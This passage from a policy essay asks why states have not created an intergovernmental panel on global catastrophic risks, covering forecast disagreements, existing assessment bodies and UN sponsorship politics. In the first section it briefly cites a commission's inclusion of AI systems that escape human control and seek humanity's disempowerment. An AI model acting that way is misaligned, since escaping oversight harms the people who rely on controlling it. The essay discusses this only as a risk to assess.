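### How far apart the estimates are

There is more reason to doubt measurements of the risks than to doubt that the risks exist. ÓhÉigeartaigh explains in *Extinction of the human species* that extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or are unprecedented, which brings "deep uncertainty" into any estimate.

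A large recent attempt to produce estimates anyway shows how wide that uncertainty is. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of experts convened through the medical journal, presented its report in Berlin on 11 October 2026. Its co-chairs are Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs a health-statistics institute at the University of Washington. The commission measured threats in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), or years of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. According to Business Today, the commissioners started with hundreds of possible threats and kept those that would account for at least a billion DALYs by 2100, had enough data to model, and could be meaningfully affected by policy.

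Seventeen threats met the criteria, and the commission labeled two of them, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, as having "extinction potential". A passage quoted in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* also includes in the AI category systems that escape human control and come to seek humanity's disempowerment or elimination, which need not involve a malicious user.

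The commission had no historical record from which to estimate the chance of extinction, so it relied on forecasts. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that these came from a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 subject experts for the odds of catastrophe by 2100. The superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the AI specialists put it at 3%.

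Some people inside the AI industry give far higher figures. Anderson cites Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic and wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, the specialists' 3% would be about 0.4% per decade, so Hubinger's estimate is at least 25 times as high. The specialists did not necessarily think the risk was spread evenly, and some of the gap may reflect events since 2022, because the field has changed quickly. The gap is still very large for people who study the same subject.

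The commissioners' report acknowledged a "wide divergence" among forecasters on AI, according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*, which explains that the figures for AI are theoretical because no malicious AI event has happened on a global scale. The estimates for obesity rest on much more data. The evidence on nuclear war falls between the two, since it has never happened on a large scale but researchers can count the times it came close. According to Common Dreams, the commission found records of 22 nuclear-weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010.

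An official who thinks that the true figure lies somewhere in this range, between 0.4% and 3%, has good reason to want an assessment. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, 0.4% means an expected 33 million deaths, and 3% means nearly 250 million. A panel that cost about as much as the IPCC would be cheap on either figure, and the disagreement would matter mainly for how much to spend on prevention. But an official who thinks that both figures are guesswork will not be persuaded by multiplying them by the world's population. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled soon enough to be scored. Nobody has a record of that kind on extinction, so there is no good way to show this official that she is wrong.

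The commission's demand for measurement affected which hazards it listed. It left out asteroid strikes and supervolcanic eruptions because they are so unlikely before 2100, according to Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*. It also left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, because nobody has made one and it is too early to quantify the danger. A general panel would exist partly for such cases. But the commission did not apply its demand for data strictly, since it kept AI on the list using forecasts instead of a historical record.

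One of the commission's three main recommendations is a "Monitor of 21st Century Global Threats to Health", which Dockrill writes would track such threats continually. Business Today describes the recommendation as better systems for spotting threats across health, climate, finance, defence and technology. This monitor differs considerably from a panel whose member states approve its findings. A university institute could probably do much of the tracking without asking governments for a mandate.

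### The warning against apocalyptic language

Three weeks before the commission reported, several members of the UN's new AI panel objected to the way some people in the industry talk about extinction. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, had claimed that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A journalist asked the panel members about such statements on 21 September 2026, at an event in New York during the General Assembly (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*).

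Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that scientists should work out what they know and do not know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her employer has a commercial interest in calmer talk, though the other speakers made similar points without that interest. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate, complained that people had long treated AI risk either as the end of everything or as hardly mattering. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel and one of the founders of modern AI research, wanted people to separate what scientists know about AI risks from plausible extrapolations, because experts still disagree about the latter. He called for a rational global discussion of both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

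The remarks are better evidence of a problem with vocabulary than of doubt about the risks. None of them denies that the risks are real, and Bengio was asking for the kind of assessment that a scientific panel provides. Scientists who advise governments want some distance from the language of extinction, much as the interviewee who preferred "tail end risk mitigation" did in 2019 or 2020. That could make it harder to propose a body with "catastrophic" in its name. It cannot explain why states had not created one earlier, because the remarks date from September 2026 and came from scientists and a journalist rather than government officials.

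### Objections to the category

Officials could borrow scholars' objections to the study of existential risk, although few of these concern whether the hazards exist. *Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, questions the field's utilitarian and longtermist ethics and argues that a small, unrepresentative group should not decide for humanity which futures count as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp want to make the field broader and more democratic, not abolish it. A biotechnology policy expert interviewed by Nathan and Hyams had a similar worry about scientists, whose social background is often narrow, and about policy "shaped by the lived experiences of a few".

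Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry criticise the field's approach to security and power. Presenting a danger as a threat to all of humanity makes extraordinary measures seem reasonable, along with concentrating power in whoever promises to carry them out. Critics can point to Bostrom's argument, cited by Nathan and Hyams, that unknown threats from new technology are a strong reason for a world government and unprecedented surveillance of individuals. A foreign ministry that associated "existential risk" with that argument would have reason to be cautious even if it accepted every scientific claim about the hazards.

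An intergovernmental panel would partly answer both criticisms, because governments from every region would decide its work plan and approve its summaries. It is uncertain whether officials have these criticisms in mind. Nathan and Hyams's interviewees gave more practical reasons for disliking the term, mainly that it alarmed people and did not match the concepts policymakers already had.

People in neighbouring professions also group these risks differently. *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies* describes a field that studies supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and advanced AI together, and concludes that such risks remain largely outside mainstream public health. The Lancet Commission included two of them, but only within a much wider category. Its definition of a threat, which Kanem called "deliberately inclusive", also covers obesity and low educational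 attainment. Obesity accounts for about 23 billion avoidable DALYs, compared with 10.4 billion for malicious AI and 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict. A health ministry that used this measure would see no special reason for a body devoted to risks that could end civilisation.

Global catastrophic risk has proved a workable category for at least one government, however. The American act of 2022 required an assessment of it, and the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency asked RAND, a policy research organisation, to help produce one. The resulting report, RAND (2024), summarises what researchers know about AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It covers all six hazards in one document, although scientists understand some much better than others. Nathan and Hyams found that their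 interviewees described much the same obstacles in AI as in biotechnology, and took this as a reason to treat the governance of such risks as one problem.

### Whether a panel needs agreed evidence

A panel needs published research and enough qualified people to judge it, but it does not need an accepted body of evidence. One of its main uses is to tell governments where experts disagree and why, and Bressler and Alstott designed their panel for this purpose. The panel could report both the superforecasters' 0.4% and the specialists' 3%, explain which assumptions separate them, and describe what evidence would narrow the gap. Bengio's distinction between knowledge and extrapolation would be a sensible way to organise such a report. The remaining difficulty is political, since the delegates who distrust the numbers would be the most likely to use the 90% rule to remove them.

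States have also founded panels on hazards that nobody has observed at full scale. They agreed to the panel on the effects of nuclear war although no two countries have ever used nuclear weapons against each other. When the IPCC began, most of the warming that worried scientists was still in the future, and when the AI panel began, experts disagreed about whether the worst outcomes feared from AI were possible.

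Measured harm is neither necessary for a panel nor enough to get one quickly. Researchers can estimate how many people drug-resistant infections kill each year, and the Lancet Commission counts these infections among its 17 threats, but states were still negotiating over a panel on them in December 2025.

A more careful version of the argument would require only partial evidence. Before they agreed to the panel on nuclear war, governments had the record of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and of many weapons tests. They had temperature records before the IPCC, and AI systems in daily use before the AI panel. But most of the hazards a general panel would cover also meet this standard. Asteroids have left craters, supervolcanoes have left layers of ash, and influenza killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Mirror life does not meet it, and AI beyond human control meets it only in part. A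 government that insisted on partial evidence could ask for a shorter list of hazards, but it would have no reason to refuse the whole panel.

Doubt may do more damage earlier, when an official has to suggest the idea to colleagues, as in the remark about the doomsday prepper. An official who expects to look foolish will not propose a resolution, whatever she believes about the risks. If this happens often, the obstacle is embarrassment, which would fade as more senior people spoke openly about the subject. Several of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees thought this was already happening, and pointed to speeches and articles by prominent figures such as Henry Kissinger, who wrote about the dangers of AI in 2018.

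Neither Finland nor the United States appears to have asked the UN for a panel. Embarrassment does not explain this, because both had already taken up the subject in public.

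## Whether existing bodies already cover the ground

A government that takes catastrophic risks seriously may still see no need for a panel because it believes other bodies already do the work. Officials who say this may be making a redundancy claim, that existing bodies already assess these risks and a general panel would repeat their work. Or they may be making a turf claim, that existing bodies would resist a general panel because it would compete with them for money, experts and attention, whether or not it repeated their work. People often make both claims together, but mapping the bodies' mandates can test only the redundancy claim. Evidence for the turf claim has to come from how agencies behave when somebody proposes a rival.

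The strict claim that a general panel would be redundant is true only if existing bodies already assess the catastrophic outcomes of every hazard on its list and of every important connection between those hazards. A weaker claim is that existing bodies leave gaps but could fill them more cheaply than a new body could.

### Who assesses what

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), first published in 2019 for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, is the fullest survey of existing bodies. It lists the treaties, agencies and expert networks that deal with each of eight hazards. Rhodes and Kemp found that international law covers several of the hazards, usually inadequately, and that no central body has the power to foresee them or coordinate responses.

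The survey is mainly about who governs a hazard, and governing a hazard is different from assessing it. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a class of weapons, but its members have no body that estimates how likely an attack is or how many people one could kill. A list of assessors is therefore shorter than a list of treaties. With the panels that states have added since 2019, it looks like this:

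| Hazard | Who assesses it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | IPCC; reports by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) | Extreme warming and tipping points |
| Biodiversity loss | IPBES | Collapse that spreads between Earth systems |
| Radiation | UNSCEAR; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on safety | Whether accident plans would work on the scale of a war |
| Natural pandemics | World Health Organization (WHO), with bodies for food and animal health | Outbreaks that could bring down a society |
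| Biological weapons | No standing assessor | Verification, and review of new science |
| Asteroids | Two expert networks linked to the UN's space committee | Preparing to survive an impact |
| Disasters in general | UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) | Catastrophes that people cause |
| Artificial intelligence | UN panel, since 2025 | How AI changes other hazards |
| Effects of nuclear war | UN panel, since December 2024 | How likely a war is |
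| Supervolcanic eruptions | No intergovernmental assessor | Nearly everything except monitoring |
| Solar geoengineering | No assessor of its own; the IPCC covers part of the science | Who might use it, and under what rules |
| Unknown hazards | None | A shared way of looking for them |

The claim that existing bodies already cover the ground is strongest for climate change. Even there, Rhodes and Kemp argue, governance concentrates on average outcomes and neglects the unlikely, very bad ones. The climate treaties contain no mechanism for a rapid response if an ice sheet or a forest approaches a tipping point, a threshold beyond which it shifts into a new state and may not return. Manjana Milkoreit, who studies climate governance at the University of Oslo, makes a similar criticism in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*. She writes that temperature targets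 and carbon budgets suit gradual, reversible change, while scientists recognise more than 20 parts of the Earth system that could tip. Researchers do assess these extremes, including in academic reports that Milkoreit helped to write in 2023 and 2025, but largely outside the bodies that governments run.

Defenders of the weaker redundancy claim have a good answer to this objection. Hughes's *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (AMR is antimicrobial resistance) explains that the IPCC's member governments can ask it for a special report on a particular topic. Governments that wanted an assessment of extreme warming could therefore commission one from a panel they already pay for. This answer does not work for biological weapons, which have no such panel. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation with about 500 staff, a yearly budget of around 70 million euros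 and a scientific advisory board. The Biological Weapons Convention had a support unit of three people at the time of Rhodes and Kemp's survey. Talks on a system of inspections had failed in the early 2000s, and universities and science academies did much of the monitoring of new research.

This weakness had consequences in 2022, when Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of breaking the convention and submitted a draft resolution to the UN Security Council calling for an investigation. It was the first time any state had used the article that allows such a complaint. The Council rejected the draft, largely for lack of evidence, according to Sundaram and Mani. A body with its own inspectors might have settled the accusation on technical grounds before it reached the Council.

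How well a risk is assessed depends only loosely on how dangerous it is, as asteroids and supervolcanoes show. Rhodes and Kemp cite estimates that a supervolcanic eruption happens about once in 17,000 years and a globally catastrophic asteroid impact once in several hundred thousand. The eruptions are therefore at least ten times as frequent, yet the system for asteroids is much better. Following recommendations by the UN's space committee in 2013, space agencies and observatories formed a warning network and a group to plan missions that could deflect an object. In late 2024, astronomers found the asteroid 2024 YR4 and put its chance of hitting the Earth above 1%, the threshold for activating the network. Sundaram and Mani report that members shared what they knew with governments and arranged more observations, which had ruled out the danger by April 2025.

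No organisation has a comparable mandate for volcanoes. Some 80 observatories in 33 countries cooperate through an association of scientists, but there is no standard international system of alert levels, and some dangerous sites lack adequate monitoring. The overview of UNESCO's programme on geological hazards mentions supervolcanic eruptions as a threat to humankind, but Rhodes and Kemp could find no work on them in the programme. Eruptions of magnitude 7, which are smaller and more common, can also cool the climate and cut harvests. Stauffer and colleagues put the chance of an eruption at least that large at one in six per century, and they know of no global fund for preparing for one.

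The most likely reason for the difference is that space agencies already had telescopes and rockets and could do something useful with a warning. Nobody can stop an eruption, so no agency already had a tool it could use against one. If that is right, gaps in coverage do not mean that governments consider the hazard small, and the gaps could be filled before any government changes its mind about the danger.

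States have filled some of the worst gaps since 2019. That year, Rhodes and Kemp called advanced AI the most neglected part of international AI law, and the closest thing to a panel was a French and Canadian initiative under the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. AI now has a UN panel, and the International AI Safety Report, written by independent experts, has covered much of the same subject. There is also a panel on nuclear war. On pandemics, governments amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, and the World Health Assembly adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025. These rules cover preparation and response, but not how bad a pandemic could become. The most prominent attempt to measure countries' readiness, the Global Health Security Index, comes from two American organisations and a consultancy. It concluded in 2019 that no country was fully prepared for a pandemic.

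This record partly supports the weaker redundancy claim. States seem able to create an assessment body when a hazard becomes pressing, and they have done so one hazard at a time. But supervolcanoes and biological weapons have gone decades without one, and no single-hazard panel is responsible for assessing how hazards affect one another.

### A nuclear war followed link by link

Suppose that two nuclear powers go to war, that smoke from burning cities cools the planet and cuts harvests everywhere, and that trade and health systems then fail. Each stage has somebody responsible for it:

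1. The war begins. The UN Security Council has primary responsibility for keeping the peace, although its five permanent members all have nuclear weapons and a veto. The decision to use the weapons belongs to national governments. No international body has the task of estimating how likely they are to do so.
2. The weapons explode. The organisation preparing for the nuclear test ban has a monitoring network that could detect the explosions, UNSCEAR assesses the effects of radiation, and the IAEA has conventions and emergency networks for nuclear accidents. Rhodes and Kemp think it unclear whether arrangements for an accident could expand to meet a war.
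3. Smoke spreads through the upper atmosphere and the climate cools. The World Meteorological Organization coordinates the world's weather services and could follow the change.
4. Harvests fail. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) reports on crops and food supplies. Stauffer and colleagues cite a study in which up to five billion people could die of hunger.
5. Countries keep their food at home, and trade in grain, fuel and fertiliser breaks down. The World Trade Organization looks after trade rules, and the World Food Programme delivers aid as long as somebody will sell it food.
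6. Hungry people fall ill while hospitals run out of drugs. WHO can declare an international emergency and recommend measures, which governments may ignore, as many did during COVID-19.
7. Survivors need help for years. UNDRR oversees the agreed framework for reducing disaster risk, the Sendai Framework, but that work has concentrated on natural hazards much smaller than this.

Although an official reading down the list could reasonably say that the UN has the subject covered, no intergovernmental body had a mandate until 2024 to follow the effects of a nuclear war from smoke to harvests, trade and health. These effects depend on one another. The amount of smoke depends on which cities burn, the number of people who starve depends on whether exporters keep selling food, and whether they keep selling depends partly on how many of their own people are sick. The new panel on the effects of nuclear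 war has a mandate to study these links, since states asked it to consider the climate, farming, public health and the world economy together. The claim that existing bodies already cover the ground is therefore much stronger for nuclear war than it was when Rhodes and Kemp wrote.

The nuclear panel takes a war as its starting point, so it does not cover what might cause that war or what else could set off the same chain of effects. A severe famine or pandemic could raise the chance of war between nuclear powers. So could AI, because military staff who rely on it may misread an opponent's intentions, and Stauffer and colleagues warn that such systems could escalate a crisis unintentionally. The AI panel, however, has no special expertise in nuclear strategy.

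The same chain can begin with a volcano or an asteroid. Rhodes and Kemp point out that global cooling would have much the same effects in all three cases, and that the preparations for surviving it would be similar too. Sundaram and Mani describe a classification that breaks every catastrophe into a vital system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and a reason why people did not prevent or soften it. In all three cases the system is food. The mechanism is a cloud of dust for an asteroid, a haze of sulphur particles for a great eruption, and smoke for a nuclear war. The reason in the asteroid's case is that nobody had the technology to deflect it, and in the eruption's case that nobody could have prevented it.

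Governments deciding whether to store grain, or to develop crops that grow in dim light, would want to know how much these measures would help in all three cases. The answers would differ in places, because a volcano would leave most of the world's ports and governments standing, while a nuclear war might destroy several of the largest food exporters. Nobody has the job of making that comparison for governments. It is probably the clearest example of work that a general panel could do without duplicating an existing body's work.

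Adding single-hazard panels cannot close gaps of this kind because the possible interactions between hazards far outnumber the hazards. Stauffer and colleagues diagram twelve hazards and drivers that affect one another. Twelve panels could cover these subjects individually, but the subjects form 66 pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2), and there are more combinations if three hazards interact. Most pairs are probably unimportant (algal blooms have little to do with nuclear accidents, for example), but someone would still have to look at all of them to say which ones matter.

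Existing bodies can manage some links without a new panel, though. WHO, FAO and the World Organisation for Animal Health run a joint early-warning system for diseases that pass between animals and people, and the latter two also share a network on animal influenza. These diseases affect the daily work of all three, so each benefits from cooperating. No two agencies have a similar daily interest in how a volcanic eruption would affect world trade.

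### The nearest substitutes

Several publications already treat catastrophic risks together, and a finance ministry could fairly ask why they are not enough. They can be judged against the IPCC, which Hughes has studied since 2008. According to Hughes, the IPCC's member governments decide which reports to produce, nominate authors, comment on drafts and approve the summary. Civil servants who take part have to read the science and agree on a position within their own government, and governments come to feel that they own the result. But the politics around the work has grown along with governments' interest in it.

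The closest substitute is the 2023 briefing note for UNDRR and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies. Stauffer and colleagues asked experts which of 302 hazards that the two organisations had already catalogued could escalate into a global catastrophe, and used 254 responses. For each hazard, they calculated the share of people answering the question who said yes. All 26 people who judged international armed conflict said yes, compared with 38 of 77 for flash floods. The ten hazards with the highest agreement made the final list: volcanic gases, deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, harmful algal blooms, nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure failure, attacks on internet-connected devices, armed conflict, and the environmental damage that conflict causes.

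The list is odd in that it includes algal blooms but not near-Earth objects, which were among the 302 hazards. Climate change and AI were missing from the catalogue, and the team added them because respondents pointed this out. The method probably explains some of this. A hazard needed only five responses to stay in the analysis, so five specialists who agreed about their own subject could in principle outscore a hundred who were nearly unanimous about another. A panel's authors would have had to defend the choice of algal blooms over asteroids to reviewers and then to governments, whereas the survey team only counted answers and consulted experts on the results.

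Stauffer and colleagues found that the hazards listed in their note shared ten features, such as global reach, rapid growth and a tendency to erode trust between countries, and they matched each feature with a weakness in current governance. They judged existing arrangements unfit for worst-case scenarios. This is awkward for the claim that a new panel would be redundant, because the note was published by UNDRR, one of the bodies said to cover these risks already.

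The review that Sundaram and Mani prepared for the same two organisations is more modest. It is an introduction to the field meant to inform the briefing note, although it is dated two years later. It concludes that governance proceeds hazard by hazard and that it is almost impossible to say with certainty who would be responsible in a global catastrophe. It also shows that authors in the United States and Britain account for about 65% of the academic literature that uses the term existential risk or global catastrophic risk, and authors in Africa for about 1%. A panel that reviewed published work would begin with the same imbalance. The IPCC has this problem too, according to Hughes, but it gives each of its working groups one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and helps to pay for delegates who could not otherwise attend. The two reports for UNDRR had a handful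 of authors, nearly all based in Britain and Switzerland.

The UN's Global Risk Report, published in July 2025, is the nearest thing to the periodic risk report that Guterres proposed in 2021. It surveyed more than 1,100 people from governments, business, universities and civil society in 136 countries about 28 risks. Its reach is far wider than the briefing note's. But it records opinions, which cannot establish how far the smoke from a nuclear war would cut the rice harvest. It also lists extreme risks alongside ordinary ones. Misinformation was among the risks that respondents thought the world was least prepared for. It may be serious, but it is a different kind of problem from an event that could kill a tenth of humanity.

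Private bodies also produce such reports. The Global Challenges Foundation has described global catastrophic risks since 2012, and the 2026 edition of its report has chapters by the chair of IPBES, an official of the UN's space office and a director at the Stockholm peace research institute, SIPRI, all of whom a general panel might well recruit. It covers climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, military AI and asteroids, but has no chapter on pandemics or volcanoes. A foundation can choose its subjects, and governments can ignore what it publishes. The monitor that the Lancet Commission recommended would have the same weakness unless states adopted it.

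None of these publications requires governments to do anything, including read a draft. If the aim is to inform people, a few good reports may be enough, and independent authors can write them faster and more freely than a panel could. But if governments have to act together on the findings, it helps for them to have argued over the wording beforehand, and these publications do little to replace a panel as a place where states agree on what is known.

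### Whether agencies would resist

There is much less evidence on the turf claim. The UN health-security official who warned Nathan and Hyams about turf battles knows the system from inside, but is only one person and was talking about new systems in general. No agency appears to have gone on record with a position on a general panel, and none has had to, because no state has formally asked for one.

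The 2023 briefing note comes closest to giving an institutional view, and that view is the opposite of what we would expect if the turf claim were true. Stauffer and colleagues, one of whom worked for UNDRR, write that central parts of government will probably have to deal with catastrophic risks, so that these do not become another burden on disaster-management authorities. They meant national authorities, but an office eager to own the subject would hardly have published that sentence under its name. UNDRR also invited researchers from Cambridge and from a Geneva institute on long-term risks to write the note with its own staff. It looks as if an office with a natural-hazards mandate was asking outsiders for help with a subject it did not expect to run, though it could also have been trying to claim new territory before anyone else did.

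Agencies might also prevent a rival without speaking against it, if people who want something new expect resistance and ask for less, as the members of the coral reef initiative did. A diplomat who has watched turf fights could drop the idea of a general panel for the same reason without leaving any record, so the turf claim is hard to refute. But current evidence gives little reason to think it explains much, because a diplomat would presumably have to consider proposing a panel before giving up on it, and there is little sign that any did.

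### A panel in a field that four bodies already share

If coverage by existing bodies prevented new panels, antimicrobial resistance would be one of the last subjects to get one. Drug-resistant bacteria were associated with about 4.95 million deaths in 2019, according to a study that Stauffer and colleagues cite. WHO deals with the problem in people, FAO in farming and food, the World Organisation for Animal Health in animals, and UNEP in water and soil. The four work together on it under a formal partnership.

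Governments asked for a panel anyway. In a political declaration at the General Assembly in September 2024, they invited the four organisations to establish an independent panel in 2025 to supply evidence for action against antimicrobial resistance, after consulting all member states on its membership and scope. They were evidently worried about overlap, but instead of rejecting the panel they set the condition that it should use existing resources and avoid duplicating work already under way.

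The consultations were slow and still unfinished in December 2025. Hughes drafted her advice for a workshop in Lagos in April 2025, when the design was still open. She urged the planners to identify both the people who hold the relevant knowledge and those who would have to act on it, and to involve both from the start. On resistance, those who must act include both farm and health ministries, and each answers to a different one of the four organisations.

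Fifteen months is not long for the UN, so the delay need not reflect rivalry between existing bodies. The panel on chemicals and waste was founded about three years after the decision to create it, even though the main UN body in that field had itself asked for the work.

The redundancy claim should have fitted this case well, but states wanted a panel despite the crowded field, so the claim fails as a general explanation. The case is weaker evidence about turf disputes, because governments asked the four existing organisations to set up the panel, and none of them faced a rival it had no part in founding. The IPCC began in a similar way, with two UN bodies as its founders, but Bressler and Alstott's panel would have no parent agency.

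Supporters could change the design and ask the agencies to found the panel together, but they would need many more than four. The bodies that already handle part of the subject include WHO, FAO, the animal-health organisation, UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization, UNDRR, UNESCO, the IAEA, and the UN's offices for outer space and for disarmament. These ten would have to agree on a budget and a secretariat for a subject that is marginal to nearly all of them. WHO, for example, has a large stake in drug resistance but only a small one in asteroids and supervolcanoes. An agency with so small a stake would have little reason to oppose a general panel or to help found one.

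## Why no group of states has sponsored the panel

Since no agency has much reason to found a general panel, the request would have to come from governments. One explanation for why none has made it is that a sponsor would do all the work for a very small share of the benefit, and would annoy powerful states. But Ireland and New Zealand did that kind of work in 2024 for a panel on the effects of nuclear war, and they succeeded even though France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against the proposal.

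### From first draft to vote

Usually one or two sponsors lead the work on a resolution, and the rest lend their names and votes. The nuclear-war panel went through the First Committee, in which all members of the General Assembly deal with disarmament:

1. Ireland and New Zealand wrote a text and placed it under "General and complete disarmament", an item already on the agenda, so they did not have to persuade the Assembly to take up a new subject.
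2. They gathered co-sponsors. The draft, the UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024), went in on 15 October 2024 with 20 names on it, and 28 more states added theirs later.
3. Ireland's ambassador introduced it for both countries. According to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Joint statement on behalf of Ireland and New Zealand*, he argued that the public needs an accurate, up-to-date account of what a nuclear war would do.
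4. The UN Secretariat estimated the cost, as it must for any draft that would require spending.
5. The committee voted. Its last phase, as a UN transcript from the following year shows, opens with general statements and explanations of vote. On 1 November it approved the draft by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions, according to the UN's meeting record.
6. The Fifth Committee, which handles the budget, considered the estimate on 13 and 24 December, the UN General Assembly records.
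7. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December. The UN General Assembly's voting record gives 136 in favour, 3 against and 29 abstentions, with 25 states not voting.

The process took ten weeks from the draft's submission. The drop from 144 to 136 votes was probably due more to the date than to states changing their minds, since five of the resolution's sponsors, including Fiji and Senegal, recorded no vote on Christmas Eve.

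A sponsor of a general panel would first have trouble choosing a committee. The Assembly discusses nuclear war in its First Committee, climate and development in its Second, and outer space and atomic radiation in its Fourth, so a draft covering all these subjects would not clearly belong in any one committee.

The UN Secretariat's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) estimated that the nuclear-war panel would cost about $300,000 over three years. The largest item was issuing a report of some 40,000 words in the UN's six official languages. Bressler and Alstott used the IPCC's $4.5 million a year as the reference point for their panel, which is about 45 times as much per year. A sponsor of their panel would have to tell other delegations where that money would come from.

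Sponsoring a panel mostly takes diplomats' time, uses up favours and causes friction with friendly states. The First Committee adopted 77 drafts in a session of about a month, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Conclude Annual Disarmament Discussion*, so Ireland and New Zealand had to compete with dozens of other texts for delegations' attention to their draft for a panel on the effects of nuclear war. France and the United Kingdom reportedly tried to get other NATO members to vote against it. None did, according to *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* by Reaching Critical Will, a group that campaigns for disarmament. But 20 NATO members abstained in the Assembly, and Norway was the only member of the alliance among the 48 sponsors.

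### The case for leaving it to somebody else

A general panel would be a public good, meaning a benefit that nobody can keep to themselves, and economists expect too few people to volunteer to pay for such goods. If its reports made a catastrophe less likely, every country would gain, and so would people not yet born, who cannot vote. If New Zealand sponsored the panel, its diplomats would do the work, but more than 99.9% of the benefit to people now alive would go to foreigners, because New Zealand has about 5.3 million of the world's 8.2 billion people. Each government is better off if another one sponsors the panel first, so all of them may wait.

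This argument doesn't account for how little work is needed, which is a few months of a few diplomats' time. If the superforecasters are right that AI has a 0.4% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and a panel would reduce that chance by one part in a thousand, the panel would save about 21 lives in expectation in New Zealand alone (5,300,000 × 0.004 × 0.001). The one in a thousand is only an illustration, but if the benefit is anywhere near this size, even a small country could justify the work for the sake of its own citizens.

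The argument also implies that states would not have sponsored the panel on nuclear war, since the benefits of understanding nuclear war are spread just as widely, yet 48 did. Ireland and New Zealand probably had their own reason to sponsor it. Both have campaigned for nuclear disarmament for decades, and an authoritative account of what nuclear war does would help them make their case. *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war* (Diaz-Maurin, 2024) quotes the climatologist Alan Robock, a leading researcher on nuclear winter, who expects the report to speed up adoption of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Many of the sponsors, including Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, had already joined that treaty.

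A general panel offers a foreign ministry much less. There is no treaty on catastrophic risk for its findings to promote, and few ministries have a department whose work the findings would support. A government concerned for the world's welfare may be sympathetic to a panel, but it seems more likely to do the drafting when the panel also serves a policy it already has.

### States that saw no need for a study

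The other part of the argument is that powerful states would not welcome the findings. Votes on the nuclear-war panel partly support this. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only China voted in favour. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against, while India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan abstained. The United States abstained in the committee and did not vote in the Assembly.

Soon after the committee's vote, Diaz-Maurin reported that none of the three opponents had officially explained its vote, but the British government did publish an explanation. David Riley, the British ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, said that the world had long known the facts, and that a panel could not produce "new" evidence, had ill-defined aims and would cost money (Riley, in *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*). He is right that nobody needs a panel to learn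 that nuclear war would be terrible, but governments of countries far from any target need to know how badly it would affect them, and the last UN study of that kind dates from 1988. In 2023 the US National Academies found that American military models concentrate on the immediate effects of nuclear weapons and only partly account for the consequences.

Riley's complaint about ill-defined aims is harder to accept. The UN General Assembly's resolution established an independent panel of 21 scientists, appointed by the Secretary-General, to examine the local, regional and planetary effects of a nuclear war over days, weeks and decades, and to deliver a report for the Assembly to consider in 2027. The resolution is vague only about what governments should do with the report.

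A less public reason came up in the United States. In May 2023 Christopher Yeaw, of a research institute sponsored by US Strategic Command, testified to a National Academies committee on the environmental effects of nuclear war. He warned that deterrence would weaken if Russia and China believed that worry about those effects had left the United States "self-deterred". This is one witness's view, and no government gave it as a reason for its vote, but it would explain why states that rely on nuclear weapons might prefer not to have a vivid official estimate of the effects.

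China also has nuclear weapons but voted the other way. Tong Zhao, who studies Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks China wanted to look more responsible than its rivals and to relieve some of the pressure over the growth of its arsenal. A nuclear power may therefore benefit from a finding that embarrasses all nuclear powers.

A general panel would affect the interests of more states than a panel on nuclear weapons alone. It would also assess AI, which matters most to the United States and China, and extreme warming, which matters to oil exporters. A sponsor would have to deal with each of these groups, though none could complain that the panel had singled it out.

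### Why Washington wanted governments in charge of the IPCC

A powerful state may also help to create a panel because it dislikes the alternative. At a 1985 workshop in Villach, Austria, organised by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), UNEP and an international federation of scientific unions, scientists concluded that temperatures in the first half of the twenty-first century would rise more than ever before in human history. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, had just seen governments sign a convention to protect the ozone layer, and he wanted one for the climate. He wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, urging the United States to act, but the American agencies could not agree on an answer (Agrawala 1997, *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*).

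The workshop's organisers set up an advisory group of six experts in July 1986. Bert Bolin, a member who later became the IPCC's first chairman, recalled that the group had "no money and no muscle". Governments had no say in its work and little idea of what it was doing.

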